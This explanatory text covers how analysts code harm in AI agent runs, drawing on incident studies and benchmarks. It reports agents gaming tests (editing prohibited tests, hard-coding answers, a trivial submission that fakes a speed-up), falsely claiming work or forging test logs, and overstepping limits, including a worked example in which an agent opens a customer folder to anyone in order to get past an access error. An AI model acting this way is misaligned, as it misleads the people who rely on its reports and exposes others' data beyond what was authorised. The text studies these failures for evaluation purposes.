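These fields add reversibility, severity and the affected party to the three labels that ATBench gives each unsafe run. Coders can save time by leaving the last five fields blank when the user authorised the action and it had only the intended effect.

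Potential severity is separate from realised harm because luck often determines how much of the potential harm occurs. In Yan's case of the deleted branch, the developer restored the branch from a copy on a server, which limited the realised harm. The potential harm was greater because nobody could have restored work that existed only on the local computer. Yan wrote a short description of each action and used it to rate potential severity before coding the outcome. This can reduce hindsight bias but not remove it, because she had already read the cases.

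The field for potential impact matters most for benchmark runs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 incidents, counts an impact as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence. By that standard, an agent that erases every file in a sealed test environment has caused no realised impact. The field for realised impact would be empty for nearly every run that researchers have used to build failure taxonomies.

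Al Hasan and Biswas show that people can code consequences on a large scale. They started with a codebook of failures drawn from 185 published papers, selected from 68,816. To find real incidents, they used three language models to filter 16,586 GitHub issues (public reports of software problems) down to 789, of which people confirmed 547. The first author open-coded 118 issues, recording the user's intention, the agent's behaviour, the severity and the consequences. Two more annotators practised on 100 issues before all three coded the rest, adding new codes when no existing one fit.

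The final taxonomy has 33 types of risk in seven groups, such as system safety, security and privacy, and trust and transparency. Besides broken constraints and destructive operations, its most common types include forgetting the context of earlier work (89 incidents), falsely claiming to have done something (86), forging evidence such as a test log (53), and presenting unsafe work as sound (50).

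The annotators agreed very closely with the first author, with κ of 0.93 on 30 issues and 1.00 on another 39. As with MAST, these scores are little evidence of agreement on the rare types. Data corruption, for instance, appears in ten of the 547 incidents, so a random sample of 69 would contain about one case.

Their severity scale combines how bad the harm is with whether it can be undone, which the table above separates. The highest score, 5, is for immediate and irreversible harm, and 4 is for severe damage that people can repair with a lot of work. A coder has no obvious score for an agent that permanently deletes something of little value. With separate fields, the coder would record the harm as low in severity and irreversible.

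The data are also users' reports, not traces, so they leave out any harm that users didn't notice or didn't blame on the agent. They are still a useful source of categories for coding traces.

Sorting consequences by keyword takes less work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) contains 150 cases in which coding agents did harm while completing a task, and groups them by words in two judges' summaries. About 58 per cent involve files or data outside the scope of the task, 51 per cent involve deletion, and 23 per cent involve loosened permissions. But these groups can't replace a severity rating, because an erased log and an erased customer database both match "delete".

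### Which categories came from the data

Studies of harm rely more on predefined categories than studies of task failure do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fixes three stages of interaction in advance (during the work, when something goes wrong, and over time) but derives the 12 failure modes within them from 695 public incidents.

| Study | Fixed first | Derived from the data |
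|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | A starting codebook from papers, and the severity scale | Types added and merged while coding the issues |
| Qu and colleagues | 24 kinds of overeager action | None of the categories, only their frequency |
| Do and colleagues | 11 measures | None of the categories, only their frequency |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Four kinds of trap, and the authorised changes | Five patterns in the runs with unauthorised changes |
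| Wang and colleagues | Three stages of interaction | 12 failure modes |
| Yan | The broad questions about each episode | Six places where a boundary can fail |

The incidents in Al Hasan and Biswas's study show why a list from the literature needs additions. None of the 185 papers covered destructive operations, the second most common type among the 547 incidents. Ten papers dealt with copyright violations, but only one incident involved them.

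Rules for fixed categories can also flag a run when nothing relevant has happened. Qu and colleagues compared their automatic rules with a person's labels on 50 runs. The rules caught every overeager run the person found, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one category, whose rule could fire simply because no files were left to inspect. That category was among the most frequent in most of the study's results, so some of the overall rates are probably too high.

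*Task Success Is Not Enough* comes closest to deriving harm-related categories from traces. Its software first compared each run with the list of authorised changes and picked out the 337 runs with unauthorised ones. The researchers then looked for patterns in those runs and found, for example, agents that guessed instead of asking, extended a change from one meeting to a whole series, or updated a linked ticket when the user had asked only for an email reply. Because they selected runs by their effects, they included successes that a search for task failures would have skipped. The shop's analyst could likewise select every run with a payment, deletion or disclosure that the owner hadn't authorised, and then use open coding on those runs.

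### Cheating on tests

An agent cheats when it gets a passing score in a way the test was meant to rule out. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) dates its recognition as a practical safety problem to 2016. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, labelled examples in MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. In one run, the agent had to speed up a script that trains a model. It submitted a link to the original, untrained model instead, which was faster only because the script no longer trained anything.

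METR started with labels for reward hacking and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. While reading, its annotators added others, such as hard-coding the answers and remarking that the task looks like a test. Most of the misbehaviour in METR's dataset, MALT, comes from 1,505 runs in which METR instructed models to misbehave. About 170 runs contain unprompted misbehaviour, and 103 of these are labelled as reward hacking. METR found the unprompted examples partly through keywords and suspicious scores, and warns that their number doesn't indicate how often agents cheat.

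A further 8,229 runs are presumed harmless, but nobody reviewed them individually. METR expects about 6 per cent of these labels to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 runs, nearly three times the number of confirmed unprompted examples. Anyone using these runs as a clean comparison group should check a sample first.

Clustering also reveals cheating, as it did with Hodoscope, because agents often repeat the same trick. Analysts then have to decide how to classify it. Calling it a competence error makes sense, since the person who wanted a faster training script still doesn't have one, and the agent may have cheated because it couldn't do the work. But the grader records a pass, and finding a loophole can take more skill than the task itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the agent often optimises the objective exactly as written, in which case the fault lies at least partly in the objective.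 Some cheating agents also solve the task. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes runs in which the agent edited the tests, which the rules prohibited, and still produced a correct answer.

Cheating is arguably a harm because the agent exceeds its authority and misleads whoever relies on the score. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), where agents repair failing services, some cheat by applying a temporary fix that passes the check instead of a lasting one. On a live system, the service could soon fail again. In an earlier version of the tasks, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine, which is a security breach regardless of its score. Most cheating in a sealed test is less serious, though, because it damages only the test result.

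It makes more sense to code cheating as a failure mode and record its consequences in the other fields. The coder records whether the agent broke a rule, whether the cheating worked and who relied on the result. *FrogNano* (2026) already separates whether a behaviour was present from whether it could have changed the score, and *Incident-Arena* distinguishes attempts, exploits and successful exploits. An agent that hard-codes the answers to a practice exercise misleads one researcher, but the same behaviour in the tests for a hospital's software may put patients at risk.

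### One successful run, coded twice

Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to make a spreadsheet of October's orders and send it to the accountant, Mr Lee.

1. The agent asks the order system for October, using the wrong date format. The system rejects the request. The agent corrects the format and receives 212 orders.
2. It saves the spreadsheet in the shop's shared folder under the name "October". The tool replies "saved".
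3. It sends Mr Lee a link, but the tool warns that he has no access to the folder.
4. It changes the folder's setting to "anyone with the link can view", then opens the link to check that it works.
5. It sends Mr Lee the link again and reports to the owner, correctly, that he can open the spreadsheet.

An analyst who codes only failed runs will not read a run that completed its task but caused harm. Even if they read it, a codebook of task failures gives them little to record.

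| Field | First coding |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Success |
| Failures | Wrong date format at step 1, corrected at once |
| Verification | Agent checked that the link works |

For the second coding, the analyst compares snapshots of the folder. The snapshots show that a file named "October" already existed and held the owner's notes about discounts she had promised customers. The folder also contains the shop's list of 3,000 customers and their home addresses. Steps 2 and 4 now each need a full record.

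| Field | Step 2 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Saves without looking for an existing file | Widens access to get past an error |
| Authorisation | Owner asked for a new spreadsheet, not a replacement | Owner authorised access for Mr Lee only |
| Effect | Notes about discounts replaced | Whole folder open to anyone with the link |
| Affected party | Owner, and the customers with promised discounts | 3,000 customers |
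| Reversibility | Yes, from an earlier version kept for 30 days | The setting, yes; copies that strangers have made, no |
| Potential severity | Low to moderate | High |
| Realised harm | None if she restores the notes in time | Unknown until somebody checks who used the link |

The first analyst might recommend the agent because it recovers from mistakes and checks its work, while the second would stop it from changing access settings. Step 4 also resembles the run with the £310 refund, because in both the agent enlarged its request after a rejection. If behaviour and harm are recorded in separate fields, the analyst can group the two runs by behaviour and still see that one cost money and the other exposed addresses.

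The second record takes more work and needs better evidence. The analyst would have no reason to suspect step 2 without the snapshots. The record also needs a list of what the owner had authorised, because otherwise a second coder might argue that sending a file to Mr Lee implies permission to give him access by any means.

### Harm outside the record

Some harm occurs after the log has ended. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent from Lovable that wrote an inverted login check, which let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the fault reached more than 170 apps. When such a run ends, the correct entry for realised harm is "unknown", not "none". The analyst can check a sample of runs again after a month or two, but someone still has to decide how long to keep checking.

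The people affected may also be missing from the log. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, and the people who lost access had never used the agent. Other harms depend on facts that the log doesn't contain. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on requests that looked ordinary but would break an organisation's rules because of facts the agent couldn't see. Agents broke the rules in 286 of 300 risky runs, and in 122 of 300 when the prompt included general rules without those facts. An analyst with only the agent's view would probably miss the violation too. Suppose one of the shop's customers has a violent former husband and has asked the owner in person to keep her address secret. An email that includes the address looks harmless unless the analyst knows about that conversation.

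Damage can also build up through actions that each look acceptable. Over three weeks, customers of a vending business persuaded the AI agent running it to give items away and set prices to zero, until the business ran out of money. A coder who reads one conversation at a time might see only a friendly discount. To catch this, the owner needs monthly totals for each kind of effect, such as all the discounts the agent granted, alongside the records of single runs.

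Calling an effect harmful is a value judgement, whichever fields are recorded. If the agent refuses a refund one day after the deadline, the customer loses £40 and the shop keeps it. The shop's coder may record this as a correct decision, while the customer may call it a harm. Severity also depends on who bears the loss. A wasted $2,400 gets the highest score on Al Hasan and Biswas's scale, whether it ruins a student or hardly matters to a bank. Two coders from the same company can agree perfectly about such cases because they share an interest. The owner would learn more by asking some customers to rate the same incidents and keeping both sets of ratings where they differ.
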